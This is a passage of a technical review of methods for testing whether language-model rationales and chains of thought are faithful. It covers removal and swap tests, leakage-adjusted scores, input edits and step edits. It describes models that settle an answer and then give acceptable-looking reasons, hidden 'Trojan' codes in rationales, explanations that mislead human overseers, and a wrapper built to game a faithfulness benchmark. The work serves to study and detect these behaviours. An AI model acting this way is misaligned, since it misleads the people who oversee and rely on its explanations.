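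For generated rationales, adding copies of questions with a blank rationale and the correct label would make the removal test easier to interpret, but would probably also encourage bypass, because these copies train the classifier to answer without the rationale. PINTO's lower-confidence target avoids rewarding a fully confident bypass, but it trains the classifier to react to the mask.

That reaction can mislead a tester. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) built a wrapper that recognises whether an input is intact and, if so, passes it unchanged to an existing classifier. If the selected words are missing, the wrapper gives the original answer a probability of 0, and if only the selected words are present, it gives that answer a probability of 1. On film reviews, comprehensiveness for randomly selected words rose from 0.01 to 0.65,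 although every prediction on intact reviews stayed the same. Hsia and colleagues did this deliberately, but a classifier trained on damaged rationales could learn a milder version of this behaviour by itself.

### Controls

One control is to train a second classifier without rationales, using the same architecture and data. If it is as accurate as the original classifier with rationales, then the rationales bring no benefit, and a large drop in the original's accuracy when they are removed can't come from losing information that the question lacks. The original classifier may have learned to depend on the rationales anyway, or the blank left in their place may have disrupted it. Retraining can't distinguish these explanations because the retrained model is not the one under test, a limitation Hooker and colleagues note in their own method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says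 that the extra computing required has kept retraining tests small, but still describes them as among the more defensible measures of faithfulness.

The second classifier could also train on rationales shuffled between cases, which would keep their length and style the same. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) used shuffled reasoning to train models on synthetic school mathematics. The models never wrote a valid line of reasoning, but they correctly answered 82% of problems that resembled those in training. If accuracy is the same with genuine and shuffled rationales, the tester should conclude that the content of the genuine rationales contributed nothing to accuracy.

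Swaps avoid blanks because the replacement is an ordinary rationale in its usual place. This also gives them an advantage over rationales made of selected words, which often become incomplete, ungrammatical sentences when separated from their context, according to *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025). But the combination of a swapped rationale and the question can be unfamiliar, so the replacement should match the original's length, style and label as closely as possible.

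A rationale from another dataset makes a poor replacement. An e-SNLI rationale about cyclists is out of place beside a multiple-choice question in several ways, so a drop in accuracy is weaker evidence that the classifier used the original rationale's reasons. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on new questions after showing them worked examples with mismatched rationales, some from the same dataset and others from a different one. The models were partly robust to these mismatches, which suggests that a rationale's fit with its example accounts for some of the accuracy it adds. But these rationales belonged to the examples rather than to the question being answered, so the experiment did not measure whether a classifier relies on the rationale for the input it is classifying.

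A swap should also leave everything else unchanged. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) used FEVER, a fact-checking dataset in which evidence may support a claim, refute it or leave it undecided. They kept each claim fixed and replaced its evidence with evidence for which a different label was correct. A classifier that read only the evidence portion of a small language model's internal states chose the label matching the new evidence about 46% of the time and kept the original label about 23% of the time. Classifiers that could also use the claim portion were more accurate on ordinary cases (about 84% against 44%) but tended to keep the original label more often. Their accuracy apparently came partly from cues in the claims. Ananthula and Kumarappan warn that even a successful swap test may reflect templates in the text rather than its meaning.

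### Counting changes in pairs

Average accuracy can hide most of the changes that a test produces. When Kumar and Talukdar removed the rationales from the Append version, accuracy fell by only 0.5 points. Either 0.5% of the answers could have changed from right to wrong with no other changes, or many right answers could have become wrong while almost as many wrong answers became right. The following counts, for two hypothetical classifiers and 1,000 cases, both match the published accuracies.

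| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without the rationale | 912 | 852 |
| Right only with the rationale | 5 | 65 |
| Right only without the rationale | 0 | 60 |
| Wrong both times | 83 | 23 |

Classifier A relies on its rationales for very few answers. Classifier B changes at least 125 answers, although the rationales help it only slightly more often than they mislead it. The published figures alone are consistent with between 0.5% and 17.1% of the answers having changed. A tester should therefore compare the answers to each case before and after the rationale is removed or swapped, and count changes from one wrong answer to another.

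The paraphrase supplies the baseline for this count. Suppose that a same-label swap changes 120 of 1,000 answers and a paraphrase changes 40, with 30 cases in both groups. Then 90 answers change only with the swap and 10 only with the paraphrase. The difference is 80 cases, or 8 percentage points. Its standard error, in cases, is

√(90 + 10 − 80²/1,000) ≈ 9.7,

so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 10 points. The 30 shared cases drop out of the difference. They probably include many questions on which the classifier was undecided and almost any change would have tipped it.

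Counting changed answers is still crude, as Siegel and colleagues point out for tests that alter the question. A shift in an answer's probability from 49% to 51% can count as a change, while a shift from 1% to 49% does not. They measure the total variation distance between the probabilities before and after, P and Q:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|,

where the sum covers every possible answer a. Suppose the classifier gives "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 with the original rationale, and 0.55, 0.05 and 0.40 after a swap. Its answer is still "have fun", but the distance is ½(0.40 + 0.02 + 0.38) = 0.40.

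Comprehensiveness measures only the change in the original answer's probability, and its positive and negative values can cancel in an average. Total variation distance covers the probabilities of all the answers and cannot be negative, so changes in opposite directions do not cancel. But its average will rarely be zero, even for harmless edits, so the tester should again compare it with the distance that a paraphrase produces. The tester should also report changed answers, since those are what affect the user.

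### LIREx, an ambiguous case

The removal results in *LIREx* (Zhao and Vydiswaran, 2020) no longer look like evidence of reliance once they are compared with a classifier trained without rationales. The system handles the same kind of sentence pairs as NILE. For each label, one network highlights the words in the hypothesis that would matter if that label were correct. GPT-2 then writes a rationale from the highlighted text, without the label as input. A selector passes one of the three resulting rationales to the final classifier along with the sentence pair.

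The selector is an ordinary classifier that predicts a label from the two sentences without using the rationales. The system then uses the rationale associated with that label. The final classifier is also trained to match the selector's probabilities instead of the correct labels. The selector's initial prediction therefore determines both which rationale the final classifier receives and what it is trained to output.

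The following accuracies, in percent, are for the SNLI development set and the part of MultiNLI's development set drawn from the same genres as MultiNLI's training data. All the classifiers were trained only on SNLI, the source of e-SNLI's sentence pairs.

| Classifier and input | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| LIREx, pair and rationale | 92.22 | 79.85 |
| LIREx, rationale removed | 90.95 | 77.10 |
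| LIREx, rationale alone | 62.40 | 43.35 |
| Classifier trained without rationales | 92.15 | 80.12 |

Removing the rationale lowered LIREx's accuracy by 1.27 points on SNLI and 2.75 on MultiNLI. Zhao and Vydiswaran conclude that the classifier depends on both the sentences and the rationales, and that the rationales "do demonstrate faithfulness". But a classifier trained without rationales was only 0.07 points less accurate than the full system on SNLI and slightly more accurate on MultiNLI, so the sentences were enough for almost the same performance. LIREx may have learned to take from the rationale what it could have learned from the sentences. In that case it would rely on the rationale but gain little from it. Or accuracy may have dropped only because LIREx handled the missing text badly.

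Another of their experiments seems to support the second explanation. When they gave a version of LIREx a random choice from its three rationales instead of the selected one, accuracy fell only from 92.15% to 91.84% on the SNLI development set and did not fall on MultiNLI. But this was a very mild swap, because the three rationales concern the same sentences and often agree. For a premise about families queuing for a ride and a hypothesis about people waiting to see a film, all three rationales distinguished the ride or the park from the film. Even a classifier that followed these rationales closely would have given the same answer each time.

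The effect was much larger when the same design used NILE's rationales, which support different labels. Choosing one at random lowered accuracy on SNLI from 91.59% to 85.97%. Zhao and Vydiswaran attribute this drop to spurious rationales, but the wording of NILE's rationales also tends to reveal the label, so the classifier may have been using the label the selector chose rather than the reasons given. They did not test same-label rationales from other sentence pairs or compare the drop with the effect of a paraphrase, so their experiments cannot show which explanation is correct.

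## Checking whether the rationale gives reasons or only gives away the answer

If replacing a rationale changes a classifier's answer, the classifier depends on something in the text, but perhaps only on the answer the text reveals. For the hamburger question, a generator might write "People eat hamburgers with friends to have fun." This states the answer without giving a reason, but a classifier could still rely on it completely. Wording can also reveal a label without stating it, as "does not imply" did in NILE's rationales.

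A careful reader can notice this kind of label leakage, but two related problems are harder to see. The generator may determine the answer before writing the rationale, then produce reasons that lead the classifier to that answer. The generator and the classifier may also share a code in the rationale that people cannot read.

### Answers settled before the rationale

Jacovi and Goldberg describe how, when a selector highlights words and a classifier receives only those words, the selector can make the decision before the classifier does. In their example, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is "disappointed" that it is so short. Suppose the selector has learned to associate the word "Iran" with bad reviews, so that changing it to "Hawaii" would make the prediction positive. If the selector has also learned to imitate human highlights, it will avoid "Iran", because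 people rarely admit to such a reason. It highlights "disappointed" instead, and the classifier predicts a negative review. The classifier's answer did depend on "disappointed", but the system's decision came from "Iran", which neither the classifier nor the user was shown.

A generator that writes its own sentences is even less constrained. It could pick "have fun" because the grammar of the question rules out "tasty", then give a rationale about friendship.

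*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* describes a hypothetical system in which a selector picks a snippet to suit a decision already made. The selector could signal the decision by word count alone, passing on the first word of a review for "positive" and the first two for "negative". Those snippets would not look like reasons. But if the selector instead passed on the three most positive or most negative words, to match the decision, the result would look quite reasonable.

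Ruling out such an arrangement requires understanding how the selector chooses. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* tested this with two systems that rate sentences from film reviews on a five-level scale. The researchers replaced single words with near-synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative", and kept the cases in which the predicted rating stayed the same. The highlights still changed in 33.5% of these cases for one system and 22.6% for the other. In the first system, over 70% of the changes affected words other than the replaced one. Graduate students who knew machine learning then studied ten of a model's decisions and tried to match highlights to the original and edited sentences. They got 45 of 80 pairs right, about what they would get by guessing. Unstable highlights make it hard to show that the selector didn't decide in advance, though they don't prove that it did.

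### Codes that people cannot read

Jacovi and Goldberg call a rationale a "Trojan explanation" if it carries information in a way its readers would not expect. For example, a selector might highlight commas for one class and full stops for another, or signal a class by leaving out any text that suggests the other classes.

Besides their test on the pattern of highlights, Jacovi and Goldberg counted the capital letters, total words and several kinds of punctuation in the highlighted text. They trained a small network to predict each system's decision from these counts alone. On news articles with four topics, it was right 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 41% when it used the same counts from the full text. On long film reviews, it was right 52% to 58% of the time, compared with 51% for the full text. Counts from the highlighted text were thus slightly better predictors than counts from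 the full text. This difference could also have an innocent explanation, because a selector that picks out names in world news will also pick out capital letters.

Training the selector and the classifier separately gives them less opportunity to develop a code together. On the long film reviews, the pattern of highlights predicted a jointly trained system's decisions 69% of the time, where chance is 50%. For FRESH, which trains the two parts separately, the figure was 54%. Separate training does not fully solve the problem, because FRESH's classifier still learns from its selector's output. On a set of medical articles, the highlights were more predictive for FRESH than for the jointly trained system (38.9% against 33.5%, with chance at 33.3%).

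Someone testing written rationales could adapt the counting experiment by training a simple model on their length, punctuation and most common words. They could also have an unrelated language model paraphrase the rationales, which should destroy a code based on wording. If the classifier's answers often change after a careful paraphrase, the tester should suspect a code, or at least that the classifier is too sensitive to style. Paraphrasing would not remove a code based on which facts the generator mentions.

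Jacovi and Goldberg propose presenting highlights as supporting evidence for the decision rather than as its cause. In their design, the classifier first reads the full text and answers. A selector then looks for a highlight that leads the same classifier to the same answer, and the user sees that highlight. The selector can't influence the answer because it has already been given, and accuracy doesn't suffer. The user learns that the highlighted words would have been enough to produce the answer, but not whether the classifier relied on them when it read the full text.

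### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a score, LAS, that reduces the credit a rationale gets for giving away the answer. LAS is based on simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict a system's answers. The observer can be a person, but Hase and colleagues mostly used a T5-Base model trained to predict the system's answers, right or wrong. During training they sometimes withheld the input or the rationale so that the model would learn to predict answers from either one alone.

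The observer makes three predictions for each item: one from the input x and the rationale r, one from x alone and one from r alone. If it succeeds from r alone, the item counts as leaking (k = 1), and otherwise as non-leaking (k = 0). Let s_i(x, r) be 1 if the observer predicts the system's answer to item i from both texts and 0 if it does not, and let s_i(x) be the same for the input alone. With n_k items in group k, the average gain in that group is

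LAS_k = (1 / n_k) Σ [s_i(x, r) − s_i(x)],

where the sum covers the items in the group. The overall score gives the two groups equal weight:

LAS = ½ (LAS_0 + LAS_1).

Suppose that 80 of 100 rationales leak.

| | Items | Right without the rationale | Right with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 60 | 76 | 0.20 |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 10 | 9 | −0.05 |
| All | 100 | 70 | 85 | 0.15 |

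The raw gain is 0.15, but LAS is ½ (0.20 − 0.05) = 0.075. The rationales that leaked the answer raised the observer's accuracy by 0.20, and the others lowered it by 0.05.

Because equal weighting gives the smaller group as much influence as the larger one, each non-leaking item in the example counts four times as much as a leaking one, and one more mistake among the 20 would lower LAS by 0.025, a third of its value. If every rationale leaks, LAS_0 has no items and the score is undefined. The adjustment is also incomplete, because it changes the weight of the leaking group but not the gain inside it. All 80 leaking rationales could simply state the answer, and LAS would still be 0.075.

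Hase and colleagues estimate that about 85% of the human rationales in CoS-E and 97% of those in e-SNLI leak by this definition. They do not regard leakage as a fault in itself, since good reasons usually point to one answer. For example, "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" would probably count as leaking, although it offers a reason.

The main comparison covered four T5 designs. In two, a separate classifier read the rationale, and in the other two, a joint model produced both the answer and the rationale. Within each pair, one design generated the rationale from the input alone and the other generated it to support a given answer. The table shows LAS in percentage points and, in brackets, the observer's accuracy when given both the input and the rationale.

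| Source of the rationale | e-SNLI | CoS-E 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 4.31 (98.36%) | 14.73 (90.11%) |
| Separate classifier, rationale from the input alone | 0.55 (93.87%) | 3.76 (82.21%) |
| Separate classifier, one rationale for each answer | 6.74 (99.84%) | 10.32 (88.53%) |
| Joint model, rationale from the input alone | −15.83 (93.72%) | −7.07 (81.05%) |
| Joint model, rationale for its predicted answer | 4.34 (99.97%) | −1.31 (92.31%) |

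The last row shows why the adjustment matters. On CoS-E, the observer predicted that joint model's answers more accurately than the human answers, yet the model's LAS was slightly negative. The design with one rationale for each answer came closest to the human scores overall. Its e-SNLI score is uncertain by about 4.5 points either way, partly because few of its rationales were non-leaking.

The same row also shows that a high LAS score isn't evidence that the classifier used the rationale. On e-SNLI, the joint model scored as well as the human annotators, but it wrote its rationales after predicting the answers, so the rationales can't have influenced the answers. LAS measures whether a rationale helps an observer predict an answer, and a rationale written afterwards can do that well.

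T5 was also imperfect at detecting leakage. When three of the researchers did the same task on 600 items, they could identify the answer from the rationale in 87 of the 214 that T5 had classed as non-leaking. Crowdworkers' ratings did not follow LAS at all. On both datasets, the best predictor of a high rating was whether T5 could predict the answer from the rationale alone. A builder who selects highly rated rationales may therefore be selecting ones that leak the answer.

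Hase and colleagues also tried training a joint model to leak less. If p is the observer's probability for the system's answer ŷ, the training rewarded

α log p(ŷ | x, r) − (1 − α) log p(ŷ | r),

so a rationale had to be informative together with the input but not by itself. For the joint model in the last row of the table, this cut leakage on CoS-E from 85.58% to 75.21% and raised LAS from −1.31 to 3.08. But of the four changes in LAS that they measured with this method, only one was statistically significant, and it was not this one.

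### Measuring what a rationale adds to a restatement

REV, the measure based on conditional V-information, deals with leakage by comparison. Chen and colleagues combine the question and its answer into a "vacuous" rationale b, such as "While eating a hamburger with friends, people are trying to have fun." They then measure what the real rationale adds to it:

REV = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | R, B).

A rationale that only repeats the restatement should score about zero. But b contains the answer, and Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *RORA* that if an evaluation model learns to read the answer from b, it has almost no uncertainty left for a good rationale to remove.

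RORA instead tries to cancel the effect of the leaking words. A small, simple model first learns to predict the label from the rationale alone. Because it is too weak to follow an argument, the words it relies on are probably shortcuts. T5 then rewrites those words once for every possible label while the correct label stays the same, so a rationale for "true" also appears in a version that hints at "false". An evaluation model trains on all the versions, with a penalty if its predictions work better on some than on others. The RORA score is this model's average gain in the log probability of the correct label over a model that receives only the question.

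Jiang and colleagues tested the measures on StrategyQA with rationales of known quality. They compared four kinds of rationale: useful facts, the same facts followed by the answer, a restatement of the question and answer, and the answer alone. For the question of whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the useful facts are that he is a person and that people can ride horses. The measures use different scales, so scores are comparable only within a row.

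| Measure | Facts | Facts and answer | Restatement | Answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| RORA without its leakage steps | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |

Only the full RORA score ranks the facts above the restatement and barely changes when the answer is added to the facts. REV did much better on ECQA, where the answer choices differ from question to question. Its score there was 0.284 for human rationales and −0.010 for the bare answer. LAS was still higher for the bare answer (0.506) than for human rationales (0.365).

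RORA's scores also correlated better with people's judgments of how much new information a rationale contained (0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV). However, its scores depend on its settings, and too strong a penalty pushes them all towards zero. It also does not check whether the stated facts are true. As with REV, the evaluation model is not the deployed classifier, so a tester still needs a swap test to find out whether the deployed classifier used the rationale.

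### Editing the input

Another way to check a rationale is to edit the input until the answer changes, then see whether the rationale mentions the edit. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* by inserting words into inputs. In one case, the premise described a man in a black suit playing in an orchestra, the hypothesis was "A tall person in a suit," and the model predicted "neutral". When the researchers inserted "blue" before "suit", the model predicted "contradiction" but explained that "A man is not a tall person," without mentioning "blue".

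Atanasova and colleagues applied this test to the four designs that Hase and colleagues had compared. They tried up to 16 insertions from a trained editor and 16 random adjectives or adverbs on each input. For 31% to 37% of e-SNLI inputs and 49% to 59% of CoS-E inputs, at least one insertion changed the answer without appearing in the explanation. They were deliberately searching for failures, so these percentages do not estimate how often ordinary explanations are wrong.

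No design was consistently better than the others. The highest figure, 59%, came from a design in which a separate classifier receives both the question and the rationale. This is less surprising given that such a classifier can react to a new word in the question even if the rationale omits it.

A second test by Atanasova and colleagues turns the explanation into a new input. One model had explained a neutral pair by writing that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. Given the premise "People are talking" and the hypothesis "They are having a chat", the same model predicted entailment, which contradicts its explanation. The researchers found such contradictions for 8% to 10% of e-SNLI inputs, although fewer than half of the explanations had a form that they could convert into new inputs.

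In the insertion test, the new word may change the answer by shifting the model's attention to another part of the input. An explanation that names that other part could then be accurate. Atanasova and colleagues think this is rare but did not test it.

The correlation that Siegel and colleagues use instead also catches explanations that pass the insertion test by copying the whole input. If m is the share of insertions that the explanations mention, T₁ and T₀ are the average total variation distances for mentioned and unmentioned words, and σ is the standard deviation of all the distances, the correlation is

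(T₁ − T₀) / σ × √(m(1 − m)).

For example, if explanations mention half the words, with T₁ = 0.40, T₀ = 0.20 and σ = 0.25, the result is 0.40. If a model copies every word, none are left unmentioned, so it can't get a high score.

This changes which explanations look better. When Llama 2 70B answered before explaining, its explanations omitted an influential word in 29.3% of e-SNLI cases and 24.1% of ECQA cases. The lower omission rate seems to favour ECQA, but the correlation was much higher on e-SNLI. Explaining first did not reliably help, since it lowered the correlation from 0.411 to 0.304 on e-SNLI but raised it from 0.172 to 0.238 on ComVE, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence defies common sense.

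The correlation still depends on matching words rather than meaning. "The horses are joyous, so they are scrawny" would score as well as the sensible explanation. A good result is evidence of descriptive faithfulness but not of causal faithfulness, because the test never changes the rationale.

### Predicting answers to new questions

A rationale is less likely to give away the answer if the observer must predict the answer to a different question. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca. It answered yes, with the explanation that most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is uncommon there. A reader would expect it to answer yes about pork belly too, but it answered no. On tasks with two possible answers, people's inferences from such explanations matched the models' answers only about 80%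 of the time. The match was no better for explanations that people found more plausible.

That experiment had no condition without explanations, so it could not show how much they helped. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added one. They showed 28 people a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and asked them to predict GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, first without its explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of that rise may come from seeing each item a second time, but a large gain in confidence with almost no gain in accuracy is bad for anyone overseeing a model.

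Some explanations were persuasive but irrelevant. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

Language models acting as observers gained far more from the explanations than people did, about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. Explanations written before the answer were no more useful to the models than those written afterwards. The models could decline to guess, so part of the gain may come from guessing more often. They also agreed with the human participants on only about 60% of the yes/no predictions. Tests of whether a rationale helps people should therefore use human participants.

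Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran the largest of these studies, with 18 models from 2025 and 7,000 pairs of cases. Most cases came from existing tables of data, such as patient records, and the two cases in a pair differed in no more than two features. Five other language models predicted how each model would answer the second case, with and without its explanation of the first. If A₀ and A₁ are the predictors' accuracies without and with the explanation, the score is

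(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

An increase from 70% to 79%, for example, removes 9 of the 30 points of error and scores 0.30.

All 18 models' explanations helped, with scores from 11.0% to 36.5%. But about 6% to 15% of explanations in the models examined were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors were wrong when given them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to either stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

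Some of these failures could be chance, since a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that faithfulness tests overlook this and should not treat a single run as definitive. Mayne and colleagues checked two models by having them answer the same questions many times. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have scored 77.8%, but the actual score was 35.6%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Random variation therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100% in both models.

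An explanation might also help because it contains general information about the task, regardless of which model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The original explanations scored higher in all five model families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, the scores were 35.9% with the original explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. The difference suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that other models lack, but roughly nine-tenths of the benefit remained when another model wrote the explanation.

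In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth found a similar pattern. They used 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about a single Wikipedia passage, and had GPT-5 mini predict the answers of three smaller models. Chains of thought raised the share of exact matches by 18 to 24 percentage points, while explanations written after the answer raised it by only 3 to 4. Much of the value of Llama 3 8B's chains must have come from information about the passage, because they also helped GPT-5 mini predict the other two models' answers, by 18.2 points on average compared with 24.0 for Llama's own.

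The answer can still leak in this way when the question changes. One follow-up asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, and the chain of thought already included this fact. GPT-5 mini correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer, but it could have done so without learning anything about how that model makes decisions.

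## Testing chains of thought by changing one step

Even if a model's answers can be predicted from its chain of thought, the chain may not have affected them, so a tester has to change the text to find out, as in the removal and swap tests. A separate classifier receives a finished rationale, but a model that writes its own chain can keep writing after the change. It may correct an error or work out the same result again.

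### Cutting chains short and adding mistakes

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, set out the tests from which later ones developed. They used a 175-billion-parameter model, trained to act as a helpful assistant, and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model wrote 100 chains for each question, with an average length of four sentences. The researchers then altered the chains in four ways:

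- They cut a chain after each sentence in turn and asked for the answer.
- They had a language model put a mistake into one sentence, then let the original model write the rest.
- They had a language model reword the beginning of a chain without seeing the question, then let the original model finish it.
- They replaced the whole chain with rows of dots, as filler.

One question stated that 30% of Huhulians own at least one television and that 24% of those own at least four, then asked what percentage of all Huhulians own at least four. In its own chain, the model multiplied the two figures and got the correct 7.2%. After an inserted mistake changed 24% to 20% in the chain, the model calculated 6%. This was not among the choices, so it picked 4.67%, although the correct choice was slightly closer to 6%. The model followed the altered step even though the question still gave 24%.

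For cuts and mistakes, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the altered chain led to the original answer against the position of the change. The area above this curve is roughly the average share of answers that changed. The table gives this area for six of the eight sets, along with accuracy in percent.

| Questions | Changed by cuts | Changed by mistakes | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain |
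|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The model's reliance on its chains of thought varied widely between benchmarks and did not match how much the chains improved accuracy. On LogiQA, the chains added only about one point of accuracy, yet the answers depended on them more than they did on any other benchmark except AQuA. On HellaSwag, the chains made the model less accurate, but it still relied on them at least as much as it did on MMLU.

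Rewording hardly affected accuracy, so the model was probably not storing useful information in its choice of words. The dots did not improve accuracy, which suggested that the benefit of a chain comes from its content and not just from the extra computation a longer text allows. That result no longer holds for every model. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) put the numbers from 1 to 100 in place of the reasoning, and many frontier models became more accurate at arithmetic. Gemini 3 and the Claude Opus models gained most, while GLM-5 showed no significant improvement. Since some models can calculate while processing filler, a tester who replaces a chain with it should also test the model with no filler.

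### Model size and the accuracy objection

To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues used a measure that needs less computation, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a chain. On seven of the eight question sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. On six, it also did so more often than the smaller models, perhaps because they could not yet make use of a chain. On addition problems, where the researchers could control the difficulty, answers stayed the same more often for larger models and for easier sums. Lanham and colleagues concluded that someone who needs faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model.

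Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with three families of open models. They found the same decline in apparent faithfulness among larger models, but it began at about 1 billion parameters in one family and below 7 billion in another. They also found that the measure is flawed because weak models often favour one letter. A model that nearly always picks "A" will give the same answer with any chain or none.

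To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the answer choices and measured how often a model picked the same letter as before the shuffle, both times without a chain. They then divided the original measure by this rate. The high scores of the weakest models fell, but the corrected measure closely tracked accuracy. The share of its variation explained by accuracy (R²) rose from 0.025 to 0.74. They therefore advise against using the measure to assess faithfulness, because a model's reasoning would appear unfaithful simply because the model is good at the task.

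Part of this link is arithmetic. If a model answers a share a of the questions correctly without a chain and a share b correctly with one, it must give the same answer on at least a + b − 1 of them. On ARC Easy, both shares were 0.96, so at least 92% of the answers had to match. The correction probably strengthens the link. With four choices, a model that follows the content of the answers will pick the same letter after a shuffle about a quarter of the time, and a model that favours one letter will do so more often. Better models therefore tend to have a smaller divisor and a higher score.

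The objection is strong if the measure is meant to test whether a chain describes the model's reasoning. It is weaker if the measure is meant to test only whether the model needed the chain, since a model that can answer alone does not need one. Even then, matching answers do not show that the model ignored the chain it wrote, because a different chain might have led it to a different answer, as happened with the televisions.

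### Editing a step and letting the model continue

Renee Jia and Di Mu turned the mistake test into a more detailed step-edit test in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. In one of their examples, someone has five apples and the model writes "She buys 3 more apples. Total = 5 + 3 = 8." The tester changes this to "She buys 7 more apples. Total = 5 + 7 = 12", deletes everything after it, and has the model continue from there. The continuation can go in one of three ways:

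- Bypass: the model writes that she has 8 apples, without mentioning the 7.
- Correction: it writes that the problem says 3, not 7, and recalculates the total as 8.
- Error carried through: it writes that she now has 12 apples.

Jia and Mu have the model continue its own text because, if they asked for the answer in a new message, the model could start again from the question. This only reduces the problem, since the question is still in the context and the model can return to it at any point.

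The researchers edited chains of thought a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through. On GSM8K, they changed numbers or operators. On MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult logic and language tasks, they inserted false statements, such as a confident claim that a wrong choice is correct. They sorted the continuations with simple rules, then used a language model to sort those the rules left unclear. The table gives the results in percent for Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which was trained specifically to reason.

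| Model | Questions | Accuracy before editing | Bypass | Correction | Error carried through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | GSM8K | 86.5 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| Gemma | MMLU | 74.8 | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| Gemma | BBH | 57.9 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 |
| Llama | GSM8K | 55.3 | 79.7 | 7.8 | 12.4 |
| Llama | MMLU | 40.8 | 7.5 | 29.8 | 62.8 |
| Llama | BBH | 40.1 | 17.7 | 16.7 | 65.5 |
| DeepSeek distillation | GSM8K | 38.5 | 83.9 | 10.9 | 5.1 |
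| DeepSeek distillation | MMLU | 52.4 | 51.3 | 46.0 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek distillation | BBH | 20.2 | 41.0 | 42.3 | 16.8 |

Gemma carried the error through to its answer about ten times as often on BBH as on GSM8K. Llama was less accurate than Gemma and carried more errors through on all three datasets. Both results fit the idea that a model depends more on its written steps when the questions are hard for it.

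The DeepSeek distillation fits this pattern less well. It carried fewer errors through than Llama on every set, even though it was less accurate on two of them. It carried the fewest through on MMLU, where its accuracy was highest but still only 52.4%. Jia and Mu think it carried fewer errors through mainly because its training taught it to check its work. They also kept only its longer chains, which excluded many easy multiple-choice questions.

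Another possible explanation is that the model found the right result in its original reasoning, if that reasoning was still in its context. This model writes a long block of reasoning before a numbered solution, and the edits changed only the solution. An auditor testing a model of this kind should edit the long reasoning as well.

### Separating difficulty from the kind of edit

Jia and Mu edited numbers in GSM8K but inserted false statements in BBH, which weakens the comparison between them. Gemma might have found wrong numbers easier to overcome. Jia and Mu therefore tried both kinds of edit on GSM8K and on multistep arithmetic, one of the BBH tasks. The table shows how often Gemma carried the error through.

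| Kind of edit | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operator | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

The harder task produced more errors with either kind of edit. Llama showed the same pattern with numerical edits, making errors about 12% of the time on GSM8K and 78% on multistep arithmetic. The size of the numerical change made little difference. Even when Jia and Mu added only 1 to a number in Gemma's multistep arithmetic, the model carried the error through 68.1% of the time.

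False statements did not give a usable comparison for Llama on GSM8K. After a firm claim about the answer, the model wrote nothing further in 97.7% of cases, apparently because it treated the claim as the end of its solution. Jia and Mu counted these cases as errors carried through but left them out of their main results. An edit can therefore change a model's answer by making it stop rather than by making it reason from a wrong step.

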